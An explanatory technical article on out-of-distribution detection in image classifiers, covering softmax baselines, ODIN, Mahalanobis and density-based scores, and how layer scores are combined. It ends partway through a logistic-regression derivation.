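# Out-of-distribution detection with proxy outliers

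## What is out-of-distribution detection, and why are real outliers missing when a detector is built?

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs that come from a different distribution than a machine-learning model's training data. A classifier gives every input a label from a fixed list. One trained on images of animals and vehicles will label a photograph of a house number "frog" or "truck", often assigning that label a high probability. A detector runs alongside the classifier and flags such inputs so that a person or a fallback system can deal with them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gives the examples of a diagnostic system that misjudges an unknown disease and a self-driving car that should hand control to a human in an unfamiliar scene.

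In-distribution data are inputs drawn from the same distribution as the network's training data. An outlier, or out-of-distribution input, comes from some other distribution. A classifier also mislabels some in-distribution images, but researchers treat finding those errors as a separate problem, called misclassification detection.

### Why a classifier can be confidently wrong

The classifiers in most of this work are convolutional neural networks. Such a network passes an image through a sequence of layers. Each layer applies a set of learned filters to the output of the layer before it, and each filter produces one feature map, called a channel, which holds the filter's output over all image positions. The numbers in these maps are the network's activations. The final layer produces one number per class, the logit $f_i$, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

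$$p_i = \frac{\exp(f_i)}{\sum_j \exp(f_j)}$$

The exponential in softmax magnifies small differences between logits. With ten classes, a logit that leads nine equal rivals by 3 yields a probability of 69%, and a lead of 5 yields 94%. An unfamiliar image can therefore receive a confident label if one logit happens to lead the others by a modest amount. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, and the top class received an average probability of 91%. For characters from printed typefaces, the average was 92%.

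Hsu, Shen and colleagues (2020) argue in *Generalized ODIN* that the trouble comes from what the softmax probability means. Training assumes a closed world, where every image is in-distribution, so the softmax output is the probability of each class given that the image is in-distribution. Suppose an image has a 10% chance of being in-distribution and a 9% chance of being both in-distribution and a truck. The conditional probability of "truck" is 0.09 / 0.1, or 90%, and the classifier outputs only that figure, without the 10% chance that the image is in-distribution.

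### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A detection score is a number, computed from a network's activations or outputs, that measures how typical an input looks. Some detectors use one score, while others compute a score at every layer or channel and combine them into a single confidence value. Either way, the detector raises an alarm when the final number falls below a threshold. An alarm for an in-distribution input is a false alarm.

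Setting the threshold is easy because it requires no outliers. Suppose a builder has 1,000 in-distribution images held out from training, and 50 of them have confidence values below 0.62. A threshold of 0.62 then gives a false-alarm rate of 5%. If the builder later runs 200 images of house numbers through the detector as outliers and 80 fall below 0.62, the detection rate at 5% false alarms is 40%. Papers usually call this the true negative rate (TNR) at 95% true positive rate (TPR), because they count in-distribution inputs as the positive class. Some report its complement, the share of outliers missed, which here is 60%.

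The other common measure, AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that the detector rates a random in-distribution input as more typical than a random outlier. If three in-distribution images have confidence values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two outliers have 0.7 and 0.5, the in-distribution image has the higher value in five of the six pairs, so AUROC is 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most outliers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, report a case where AUROC is 89.9% but the detector catches only 40.2% of the outliers at a 5% false-alarm rate.

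### How detectors came to depend on outliers

A builder can set a detector's threshold with in-distribution data alone, but choosing weights and settings that detect outliers well requires either outliers or an assumption about what outliers would do. Suppose a detector adds two scores, one from an early layer and one from a late layer, with weights still to be chosen. Whatever the weights, the builder can move the threshold until exactly 5% of in-distribution images raise an alarm. The same is true of a score made of random numbers, so meeting the 5% target doesn't distinguish a good weighting from a useless one.

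The earliest detector in this line of work avoids the difficulty because it has nothing to tune. Hendrycks and Gimpel used the classifier's maximum softmax probability as the detection score. This probability is a bad estimate of how likely the classifier is to be right, but it tends to be lower for outliers than for in-distribution images, which is all a detector needs. The AUROC was 95% for a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with photographs of scenes as outliers. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021), this work coined the term "out-of-distribution detection", and it repurposed existing image collections as outliers, a practice that has lasted.

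*Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) introduces ODIN, which improves on the softmax baseline with two adjustments, each with its own setting. The first setting is a temperature $T$, which divides every logit before the softmax. At $T = 1$, a close runner-up lowers the top probability, which penalises many in-distribution images. For example, a dog image's logit for "cat" can be nearly as high as its logit for "dog", even though its logits for "car" and "truck" are far lower. At a temperature such as 1,000, the ordering of images depends almost entirely on the average lead of the top logit over all the others, which tends to be larger for in-distribution images.

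The other adjustment is a small change to the image before scoring:

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$

Here $S(x;T)$ is the maximum softmax probability at temperature $T$, and $\varepsilon$ is the step size. Every pixel moves by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the score. To first order, $\log S$ rises by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient's entries. In-distribution images tend to have larger gradients, so their scores rise more, which widens the gap between them and out-of-distribution images. This benefit is lost if $\varepsilon$ is too large.

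To choose $T$ and $\varepsilon$, Liang and colleagues held out 1,000 images from each outlier dataset, tried ten temperatures and 21 step sizes, and kept the pair that missed the fewest held-out outliers at 5% false alarms. They then tested on the remaining images of the same dataset. For a CIFAR-10 network and cropped images from TinyImageNet, a collection of everyday objects, the detection rate rose from 65.3% with the softmax baseline to 95.7%. The gain is large, but the detector was tuned on the same kind of outlier it was tested on, and in real use the outliers are not known in advance. *Learning Confidence for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2018) makes a similar point about thresholds, and pools five sets of real images under a single threshold to mimic real use.

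Liang and colleagues argued that the choice of tuning outliers hardly matters, and their own cross-tests partly support this. With one CIFAR-10 network, six of seven outlier datasets led to the same step size for ODIN. The exception was a set of cropped scene photographs, for which the best step size was zero. ODIN tuned on those photographs missed 14.9% of downsized TinyImageNet images instead of 7.5%.

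Later results are less encouraging. Lee and colleagues tuned ODIN for a CIFAR-100 network (the same kind of photographs in 100 classes) using adversarially perturbed images instead of real outliers. Its detection rate for house numbers fell from 62.7% with real outliers to 12.2%, below the 20.3% of the untuned softmax baseline. Hsu and colleagues fixed $T$ at 1,000 and chose $\varepsilon$ from in-distribution data. For a CIFAR-10 network, they measured 48.7% on house numbers, against the 86.2% that Lee and colleagues had reported for ODIN tuned on house numbers. This comparison is rougher because the two groups trained their networks separately and searched different step sizes. On CIFAR-100 with TinyImageNet as outliers, the detection rate was higher when ODIN was tuned without outliers (59.4%) than with them (42.6%).

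### Why the outliers are missing

The builder of a detector knows what the training data look like, but outliers can be anything else. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has about 7,400 digits, and any sample covers only a tiny fraction of them. Lee and colleagues call tuning on outliers "often impossible" because they are not known in advance. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data*, add that realistic outliers can be sensitive, and that collecting them can be costly or operationally infeasible. Which inputs count as outliers also depends on the trained model, so one builder's collection may not suit another's model.

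A partial sample of outliers can mislead, which is arguably worse than having none. Hsu and colleagues trained a network on photographs of 173 classes of objects and tested a distance-based detector that they had not tuned on outliers. Its AUROC was 99.9% for Gaussian noise and 53.6% for photographs of objects from other classes. A builder who tested only on noise would have judged the detector nearly perfect, even though its performance on unfamiliar objects was close to chance. Mondal and colleagues tuned several recent detectors on different outlier datasets and found that the choice of dataset changed both the detectors' error rates and which one performed best.

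Much of this variation corresponds to how closely the outliers resemble the training data. Near outliers, such as CIFAR-100 images for a CIFAR-10 network, resemble it closely and are generally harder to detect. Far outliers, such as house numbers, hardly resemble it at all. In tests by Liang and colleagues, ODIN detected 92.5% of downsized TinyImageNet images with a CIFAR-10 network, but only 52.8% of CIFAR-100 images. With a CIFAR-100 network, it detected 18.6% of CIFAR-10 images. However, resemblance as a person would judge it doesn't always predict how hard outliers are to detect. Hsu and colleagues included house numbers in their tests as a difficult case because generative models trained on CIFAR-10 had assigned higher likelihoods to them than to CIFAR-10 images.

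Even so, tuning on real outliers remains common. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) notes that some earlier studies tuned on the test samples themselves, and avoids this by using a separate set of validation outliers that share no classes with the test outliers. *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) selects settings by AUROC on validation data that include outliers, taken from the standard benchmark suite OpenOOD. Such precautions make comparisons between detectors fairer but do not help a builder who has no outliers.

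### The benchmark

Much of the evidence on proxy outliers comes from a 2018 test by Lee and colleagues. They trained a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet on each of three datasets. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training and 10,000 test images in ten classes, which *Open-set Adversarial Defense* (2020) describes as four of vehicles and six of animals. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images in 100 classes. SVHN (Street View House Numbers) has 73,257 training and 26,032 test images of digits from Google Street View. The networks correctly classify 94 to 95% of test images for CIFAR-10, about 78% for CIFAR-100 and 96 to 97% for SVHN.

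The outliers for the networks trained on CIFAR come from SVHN, TinyImageNet and LSUN. TinyImageNet has 10,000 images from 200 classes, and LSUN has 10,000 images of ten kinds of scene, such as bedrooms, churches and kitchens. Lee and colleagues shrank the images in both sets to 32 by 32 pixels. For the networks trained on SVHN, CIFAR-10 replaces SVHN as an outlier set. There are 18 combinations of network, training data and outliers, and none pairs CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100. The detectors were tuned on 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 outliers of the kind they had to detect.

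The table gives the detection rates at a 5% false alarm rate that Lee and colleagues report for the softmax baseline and for ODIN tuned on real outliers.

| Training data | Outliers | DenseNet, softmax | DenseNet, ODIN | ResNet, softmax | ResNet, ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 40.2% | 86.2% | 32.5% | 86.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 58.9% | 92.4% | 44.7% | 72.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 66.6% | 96.2% | 45.4% | 73.8% |
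| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 26.7% | 70.6% | 20.3% | 62.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet | 17.6% | 42.6% | 20.4% | 49.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN | 16.7% | 41.2% | 18.8% | 45.6% |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 69.3% | 71.7% | 78.3% | 79.8% |
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 79.8% | 84.1% | 79.0% | 82.1% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 77.1% | 81.1% | 74.3% | 77.3% |

Outliers are hardest to detect with the CIFAR-100 networks, where ODIN misses more than half of the TinyImageNet and LSUN images even when tuned on real outliers. Tuning helps little with the SVHN networks because the plain softmax score already catches most outliers.

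### Doing without real outliers

A builder who lacks real outliers can use proxy outliers, which are artificial or borrowed examples that stand in for them. Lee and colleagues made theirs from in-distribution images with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which moves every pixel by a small fixed step in the direction that raises the network's loss. Proxies made this way are called adversarial proxies. Mondal and colleagues tested Gaussian noise and classes withheld from training as proxies. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) chooses a detector's setting with outliers synthesised from in-distribution data. Other methods use no outliers, real or proxy. Hsu and colleagues set ODIN's step size without them, and *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019) builds a detector from in-distribution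 examples alone.

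## How does a single layer or channel yield a detection score?

A convolutional layer's output is too large to model directly. A layer with 64 channels of 32 by 32 positions produces 65,536 numbers per image, and a covariance matrix for them would have about 2.1 billion distinct entries. Detectors therefore usually average each channel over all positions, which turns the layer's output into a vector of 64 numbers. They then score either the whole vector or each number in it separately.

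### What channel averaging discards

Averaging removes the position of each response, which suits a classifier because a dog should get the same label wherever it appears in the image. It also removes how the responses are spread. A channel with the values 1, 1, 1 and 1 has the same average as one with the values 4, 0, 0 and 0, although only the second contains a strong response.

Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *DAVIS*, measured how much this loss matters at the last layer before the logits in classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced each channel's average $\mu$ with either the channel's maximum or $\mu + \gamma\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation over image positions and $\gamma$ is a setting. For the Swin-B network, scored by distance to the nearest training images, $\mu + \gamma\sigma$ raised the mean detection rate over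 five outlier sets from 30.9% to 62.8%. The maximum raised it to only 33.3%, improving detection of texture photographs (from 45.5% to 63.6%) but worsening it for one set of scenes (from 17.6% to 14.9%). For ResNet-50 with a different score, $\mu + \gamma\sigma$ reduced the number of missed outliers by only about 8%.

### The Mahalanobis score

The layer score of Lee and colleagues measures how far the vector of channel averages lies from the nearest class. Write $f(x)$ for this vector at one layer. From the training images, a builder computes the mean vector $\mu_c$ of each class $c$ and a single covariance matrix for all classes:

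$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_c \sum_{i:\,y_i=c} \big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)\big(f(x_i)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training images and $y_i$ is the class of image $i$. The diagonal of $\Sigma$ holds the variance of each channel around its class means, and the other entries show how strongly each pair of channels varies together. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class:

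$$M(x) = -\min_c \big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)$$

A small example shows how this differs from ordinary Euclidean distance. Suppose a layer has two channels that tend to rise and fall together. The class mean is (3, 3), each channel has a variance of 1, and the covariance between them is 0.8:

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}1 & 0.8\\ 0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.36}\begin{pmatrix}1 & -0.8\\ -0.8 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

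| Input | Difference from the mean | Squared Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | (1, 1) | 2 | 1.1 |
| (4, 2) | (1, −1) | 2 | 10 |
| (5, 5) | (2, 2) | 8 | 4.4 |

The inputs (4, 4) and (4, 2) are at the same Euclidean distance from the mean, but (4, 2) has a much larger Mahalanobis distance because it breaks the pattern that the two channels move together. Even (5, 5), at twice the Euclidean distance, counts as more typical than (4, 2). With several classes, the detector calculates the Mahalanobis distance to each class mean and keeps the smallest.

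Lee and colleagues justify the score by a link to the softmax classifier. Suppose the vectors of each class follow a Gaussian distribution, all classes share the covariance $\Sigma$, and all are equally common. The probability of each class given $f(x)$ is then a softmax with the logits

$$\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f(x) - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mu_c^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c$$

Gaussian classes thus lead to a softmax classifier of the usual form, which makes it plausible, though not certain, that a trained network's features are roughly Gaussian. The term $f(x)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}f(x)$ grows as an input moves away from all classes, but it is the same for every class, so it cancels out of the softmax. An input far from every class can therefore get a high softmax probability if one class is much nearer than the others, even though its Mahalanobis score is very low.

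Lee and colleagues optionally add ODIN's pixel step, using the Mahalanobis score instead of the softmax probability. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as the outliers, the last layer's score alone detected 54.5% of the outliers. Adding the pixel step, tuned on real house numbers, raised this to 92.3%.

### What information the score uses

The link to the softmax suggests that the Mahalanobis score detects outliers with the same information that the network uses to classify. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, found otherwise. They split the squared distance into contributions from the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$, which are uncorrelated directions in feature space:

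$$\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(f(x)-\mu_c\big) = \sum_i \frac{y_i^2}{\lambda_i}$$

Now $y_i$ is the deviation from the class mean along direction $i$, and $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the training data along it. In the two-channel example, the variance is 1.8 along the diagonal where both channels rise together and 0.2 along the diagonal where one rises as the other falls. The input (4, 4) deviates from the mean only along the first diagonal, and (4, 2) only along the second. Both have a squared deviation of 2, so their squared distances are 2 / 1.8 ≈ 1.1 and 2 / 0.2 = 10. Dividing by the variance gives a large weight to deviations in directions where the training data hardly vary.

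Kamoi and Kobayashi compared high- and low-variance directions in the 512 final features of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. A simple classifier was 94.1% accurate using only the nine directions of largest variance, the same as with all 512. Using only the other 503, it was 20.5% accurate, compared with 10% for guessing. The low-variance directions were more useful for detecting house numbers. The AUROC was 93.9% with all directions, 94.1% with the 503 of low variance and 88.1% with the top nine, slightly below the 89.3% of Euclidean distance. House numbers varied more than in-distribution images along the low-variance directions, which explains why these directions separate the two groups.

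If the score mostly uses information that is irrelevant to classification, it may not need class labels. Kamoi and Kobayashi replaced the class means with a single mean for all training images and recomputed the covariance around it, and the AUROC remained 93.9%. In a full detector that combined several layers, this class-free version also did about as well as the original when they tuned the detector on the same kind of outlier it had to detect. When they tuned on house numbers and tested on LSUN scenes, neither version was consistently better. For a CIFAR-100 ResNet, the AUROC was 76.7% without class labels and 43.4% with them, but for a CIFAR-10 DenseNet it was 93.0% without and 98.4% with them.

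The importance of low-variance directions depends on the network. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, 2025) repeated this kind of analysis on large pretrained image models. One vision transformer detected outliers best when the score used mainly low-variance directions, as Kamoi and Kobayashi would predict. Other models came close to their best performance with a few high-variance directions.

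### Correcting for the length of the feature vector

The shared Gaussian model fails systematically on many recent networks. If a class's features followed a high-dimensional Gaussian, their vectors would all have nearly the same length. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) found that lengths instead vary widely, both within and between classes. In the SwinV2-B network, short vectors were scored as typical and long ones as atypical, whether or not the image was an outlier. Many outliers have short vectors, so the score missed them. This also explains why the Mahalanobis score can miss plain black or single-colour images, which produce weak activations throughout the network.

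Their remedy is to divide each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance and the score:

$$\hat f(x) = \frac{f(x)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert}$$

Normalisation turns both (3, 4) and (0.3, 0.4) into (0.6, 0.8), so only the proportions between channels still matter. Müller and Hein normalised the final features of 44 ImageNet models and tested them with five outlier sets. The mean detection rate rose from 57.5% to 65.1%, with improvements for all but three models. Two of those three were trained with a recipe that already produces vectors of fairly similar length, so normalisation had little to correct. The biggest gains came on models where the score without normalisation had failed. For SwinV2-B, the detection rate rose from 58.4% to 73.3%. In a separate set of 17 tests with synthetic images, a SwinV2 network missed more than a tenth of the images in ten tests without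 normalisation and in none with it.

The improvement is smaller for networks like those in the 2018 benchmark. For a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, normalisation raised the mean detection rate from 23.4% to 25.5%. Müller and Hein suggest that the problem with feature length is less severe at this scale. Both rates are low because this test used only the final features and included near outliers such as CIFAR-10.

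Janiak and colleagues vary the strength of the normalisation by dividing the vector by its length raised to a power $\beta$, so that $\beta = 0$ leaves it unchanged and $\beta = 1$ gives it unit length. The best value varied widely between models and outlier sets, and was sometimes negative, which makes long vectors even longer. To choose $\beta$ without outliers, they measure the number of directions in which in-distribution features vary within a small neighbourhood, and how quickly the within-class variance of these features falls from the largest direction to the smallest. They multiply the two and pick the $\beta$ at which the product has its clearest peak or trough. Over 12 ImageNet models, the mean share of missed outliers was 37.2% with the plain score, 36.0% with unit length and 35.3% with the chosen $\beta$.

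### Residual flow: a learned correction to the Gaussian

Normalisation changes the features to suit the Gaussian model, whereas *Deep Residual Flow for Out of Distribution Detection* (Zisselman and Tamar, 2020) replaces the Gaussian with a more flexible model. A Gaussian can describe stretched or tilted clouds of points but not curved ones. Suppose one channel varies symmetrically around zero and another is always close to the square of the first. The input (2, 4) fits this pattern, unlike (0, 4), but a Gaussian gives (0, 4) a higher density because the channels have zero covariance and 0 is closer to the first channel's mean.

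Zisselman and Tamar use a normalising flow, which is an invertible function $g$ that maps feature vectors to points that follow a standard Gaussian. The density of a feature vector $v$ is then

$$\log p(v) = \log p_Z\big(g(v)\big) + \log\left|\det\frac{\partial g}{\partial v}\right|$$

where $p_Z$ is the standard Gaussian density and the last term accounts for how much $g$ stretches or compresses space. If $g$ is linear, fitting it to the training data gives exactly the Gaussian model behind the Mahalanobis score. Such a $g$ subtracts the mean, rotates the vector onto the eigenvectors of $\Sigma$ and divides each coordinate by its standard deviation.

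The residual flow starts with this linear step and adds ten non-linear blocks. Each block splits its input into two halves, $v_1$ and $v_2$, leaves the first unchanged and transforms the second:

$$z_1 = v_1, \qquad z_2 = v_2 \odot \exp\big(s(v_1)\big) + t(v_1)$$

Here $\odot$ means element-by-element multiplication, and $s$ and $t$ are small neural networks. The block is easy to invert because $v_1$ is still available for computing $s$ and $t$. In the curved example, a block with $s = 0$ and $t(v_1) = -v_1^2$ would map (2, 4) to (2, 0) and leave (0, 4) unchanged, so the second coordinate would show the departure from the curve. Between blocks, the model reorders the coordinates so that each can influence the others.

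Zisselman and Tamar set the last layers of $s$ and $t$ to zero at the start, so every block does nothing and the model is identical to the fitted Gaussian. Training then adjusts the blocks to make in-distribution features more probable, and ends when the probability of 10,000 held-out training images stops rising. On the first layer of a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, with TinyImageNet as outliers, the AUROC rose steadily from 97.0% for the Gaussian to 98.4%. An ordinary flow without the Gaussian starting point began much lower, rose erratically and reached only 97.0%.

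The full detector combines several layers. When Zisselman and Tamar tuned it on real outliers, the gains were largest where the Gaussian model had missed more outliers. For a CIFAR-100 DenseNet with LSUN scenes, the detection rate rose from 83.6% to 96.3%. For a CIFAR-10 ResNet with house numbers, where the Mahalanobis detector already caught 96.4%, it rose to 96.5%. The main drawback is the amount of training, since the method fits a separate flow for each class at each layer, or 100 flows per layer for a CIFAR-100 network. Scoring a new image adds little time compared with running the classifier.

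### One density per channel

Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues (2020), in *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*, avoid modelling the whole vector. They give each channel its own score, based on how close its average lies to the averages that the same channel produced for training images. For channel $c$ of layer $l$, the score is

$$\hat p_{lc}(x) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\exp\!\left(-\frac{\big(f_{lc}(x)-f_{lc}(x_i)\big)^2}{\sigma_{lc}^2}\right)$$

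where $f_{lc}(x)$ is the channel's average for image $x$, $N$ is the number of training images used and $\sigma_{lc}$ is the kernel width. Each training value contributes almost 1 if the new value is close to it and almost 0 if it is several kernel widths away.

Suppose the training values are 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 and the kernel width is 0.2. A test value of 1.05 differs from them by 0.15, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.15. The four kernel contributions are 0.570, 0.939, 0.939 and 0.570, and the score is their mean, about 0.755. A test value of 1.6 is at least 0.4 away from every training value and scores about 0.005.

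These scores are not true probability densities because the kernel is unnormalised. Dividing them by $\sigma\sqrt{\pi}$, which is 0.354 in this example, would make the area under the curve equal 1. This factor is the same for all images within a channel, so omitting it doesn't change their ranking. It does change the scale of one channel relative to another, but the learned weights that later combine the channels can compensate.

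The kernel width matters much more. With a width of 0.02, even the ordinary value 1.05 would score only 0.001, because no training value is nearly equal to it. With a width of 2, the two test values would get similar scores, 0.997 and 0.925. Erdil and colleagues set the width from the distance between a training value and its $k$-th nearest neighbour. They try seven values of $k$ from 1 to 50 and keep the one that best separates held-out training images from adversarially perturbed copies. These copies are proxy outliers, so proxy outliers influence the individual scores before any weights are learned.

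The method uses no class labels, so it also works for networks that are not classifiers. Unlike a single Gaussian, the density can have several peaks, for instance if a channel responds strongly to trucks and weakly to animals. However, a value typical of trucks then counts as typical in any image, including one of a dog. To limit memory and computing time, Erdil and colleagues compare each test image with a random subset of 5,000 training images.

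### Estimating a covariance or ignoring dependence

The Mahalanobis score needs a covariance matrix, whose number of entries grows with the square of the number of channels. A layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct variances and covariances, while one with 2,048 has about 2.1 million. Inverting the matrix amplifies estimation errors. If the training sample happens to vary too little in some direction, the estimated variance there is too small, and dividing by it makes ordinary new images look distant. The low-variance directions that Kamoi and Kobayashi found useful also get the largest weights, so the score can depend heavily on small variance estimates.

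*Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, by Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022), uses simulated data to demonstrate the problem. They drew training and test points from the same Gaussian with 2,000 dimensions, each with a variance of 1. With the true covariance, a typical point would lie at a distance of about 45 from the mean. With a covariance estimated from 5,000 training points, test points lay so far from the mean that outliers were distinguishable only beyond a distance of about 62. With 20,000 training points, this limit fell to about 50. In another simulation, with two classes of 1,000 training points each, the Mahalanobis score did no better than chance, while a method based on the local density of neighbouring points reached an AUROC above 80%.

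Sharing one covariance matrix between classes reduces the error because it uses all the training images. CIFAR-100 has 50,000 training images for a shared matrix but only 500 for each class, which is too few to give an invertible covariance matrix for 512 channels. Zisselman and Tamar found that class-specific matrices could make detection worse, particularly on CIFAR-100. When even the shared matrix has no inverse, Lee and colleagues use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the training data do not vary, so an outlier that differs only in those directions would go undetected.

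Channel-wise densities avoid this problem because estimating a curve for one number takes far fewer samples than estimating millions of covariances, but they ignore dependence between channels. In the two-channel example, (4, 2) is an outlier only because its two values rarely occur together. Each value is one standard deviation from the mean, just as in (4, 4). Erdil and colleagues argue that the logistic regression that combines the channels accounts for dependence. It can reduce the weights of channels that duplicate one another, but its output depends only on a weighted sum of the channel scores. If each channel's values are spread symmetrically around 3, (4, 4) and (4, 2) therefore get the same confidence value whatever the weights.

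Which drawback is greater depends on the data. Maciejewski and colleagues compared four distances on the final features of two networks. One distance uses only the variance of each channel, so it ignores dependence between channels, like the channel-wise densities. The table gives detection rates at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Training data and network | Outliers | Euclidean | Variances only | Shared covariance | One covariance per class |
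|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | SVHN | 55.0% | 13.6% | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-101 | CIFAR-100 | 41.6% | 35.8% | 24.1% | 37.6% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | SVHN | 12.2% | 37.3% | 29.1% | 19.4% |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-169 | CIFAR-10 | 15.5% | 9.3% | 8.1% | 10.1% |

With house numbers as outliers, ignoring dependence gave the best result for one network and by far the worst for the other. The shared covariance of Lee and colleagues did worst on the near outliers for both networks. This agrees with the simulations, in which errors in the covariance mattered most when outliers were close to the training data.

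### The best layer depends on the outlier

All of these scores can be computed at any layer, and the choice of layer has a large effect. Lee and colleagues measured the AUROC of the Mahalanobis score at each block of a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, using house numbers, TinyImageNet, LSUN and images altered by the DeepFool adversarial attack as outliers. The best block depended on the outliers. For TinyImageNet, LSUN and DeepFool, early blocks often did better than the last one. Zisselman and Tamar's first-layer result also suggests that early layers can detect outliers well. Its AUROC of 97.0% for TinyImageNet is close to the 98.2% that the full Mahalanobis detector reached with several layers and tuning on real outliers.

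A likely reason is that early layers respond to texture and other local detail, while late layers respond to the kind of object shown. Resized photographs can differ from CIFAR images in local detail even when they show similar objects. *Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tries to capture both kinds of information. It joins 128 channel averages from an early stage of a ResNet-18 to 512 from the last stage, then computes a single normalised Mahalanobis distance. The detector reached a mean AUROC of 94.8% with a CIFAR-10 network, but its final step was trained partly on real house numbers, which were also one of the three test sets.

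Lee and colleagues score each layer separately and add up the scores with learned weights. For the CIFAR-10 ResNet with house numbers as outliers, they learned the weights from real house numbers. Combining the layers raised the detection rate from 54.5% with the last layer alone to 91.5% without changing the pixels, and to 96.4% with the pixel step.

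## How are many scores combined into one confidence value?

Adding the raw scores of several layers or channels lets those with the largest scores dominate, and counts information that several of them share more than once. Detectors that combine scores therefore usually put them on a common scale and add them with weights fitted by logistic regression.

### Scale and repetition

If the features of a layer with $n$ channels follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an in-distribution image from its class mean averages $n$, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2n}$. This gives about 64 ± 11 for a layer with 64 channels and 512 ± 32 for one with 512. If an outlier's squared distance is three standard deviations above average at the smaller layer and average at the larger one, the sum of the two squared distances rises by 34, which is only one standard deviation of that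 sum.

One remedy is to divide each layer's distance by its number of channels, which prevents deep layers from weighing more, according to the survey *Out-of-distribution Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024). Under the Gaussian model, this equalizes the layers' averages but not their standard deviations, which become 0.18 for the smaller layer and 0.06 for the larger one, so the smaller layer now dominates.

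Standardisation corrects both. If $M_\ell(x)$ is the score of image $x$ at layer $\ell$, and $m_\ell$ and $\tau_\ell$ are the mean and standard deviation of that score over in-distribution images, the standardised score is

$$s_\ell(x) = \frac{M_\ell(x) - m_\ell}{\tau_\ell}$$

After standardisation, a value of −2 at any layer means two standard deviations less typical than average. Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023), in *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks*, standardise with the training images. Held-out images would be safer, because the class means and covariance come from the training images, which therefore tend to lie closer to the means than new images do. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection with Markov Logic Networks* (2025) instead replaces a score with its p-value, the share of in-distribution inputs with a score at least as extreme.

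Standardising the scores does not correct for repeated information. Neighbouring layers often respond to similar features, especially in a ResNet, where each block adds a correction to its own input. Suppose nine of ten standardised scores are identical and the tenth is independent. An outlier that lowers only the tenth score, by 4, lies 0.4 standard deviations below the average sum. If the detector counted the nine copies once, the same outlier would lie 2.8 standard deviations below the average.

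One unhelpful layer can also weaken an unweighted sum. Anthony and Kamnitsas trained a ResNet on chest X-rays without pacemakers and used X-rays with pacemakers as outliers. Adding the raw Mahalanobis distances with equal weights gave an AUROC of 64.5%. Leaving out the last hidden layer, which reached only 57.1% by itself, raised this to 71.4%.

### Logistic regression

A weighted sum can give such a layer less influence. With a weight $w_\ell$ for each score and a bias $b$, the sum and the resulting probability are

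$$z(x) = b + \sum_\ell w_\ell\, s_\ell(x), \qquad p(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z(x)}}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the estimated probability that $x$ is in-distribution. To learn the weights, a builder collects example images, labels each in-distribution image $t_i = 1$ and each outlier $t_i = 0$, and minimises the loss

$$L = -\sum_i \Big[t_i \log p_i + (1-t_i)\log(1-p_i)\Big]$$

An outlier with $p_i = 0.1$ adds 0.11 to the loss, and one with $p_i = 0.9$ adds 2.30. The derivatives are

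$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial b} = \sum_i (p_i - t_i), \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_\ell} = \sum_i (p_i - t_i)\, s_\ell(x_i)$$

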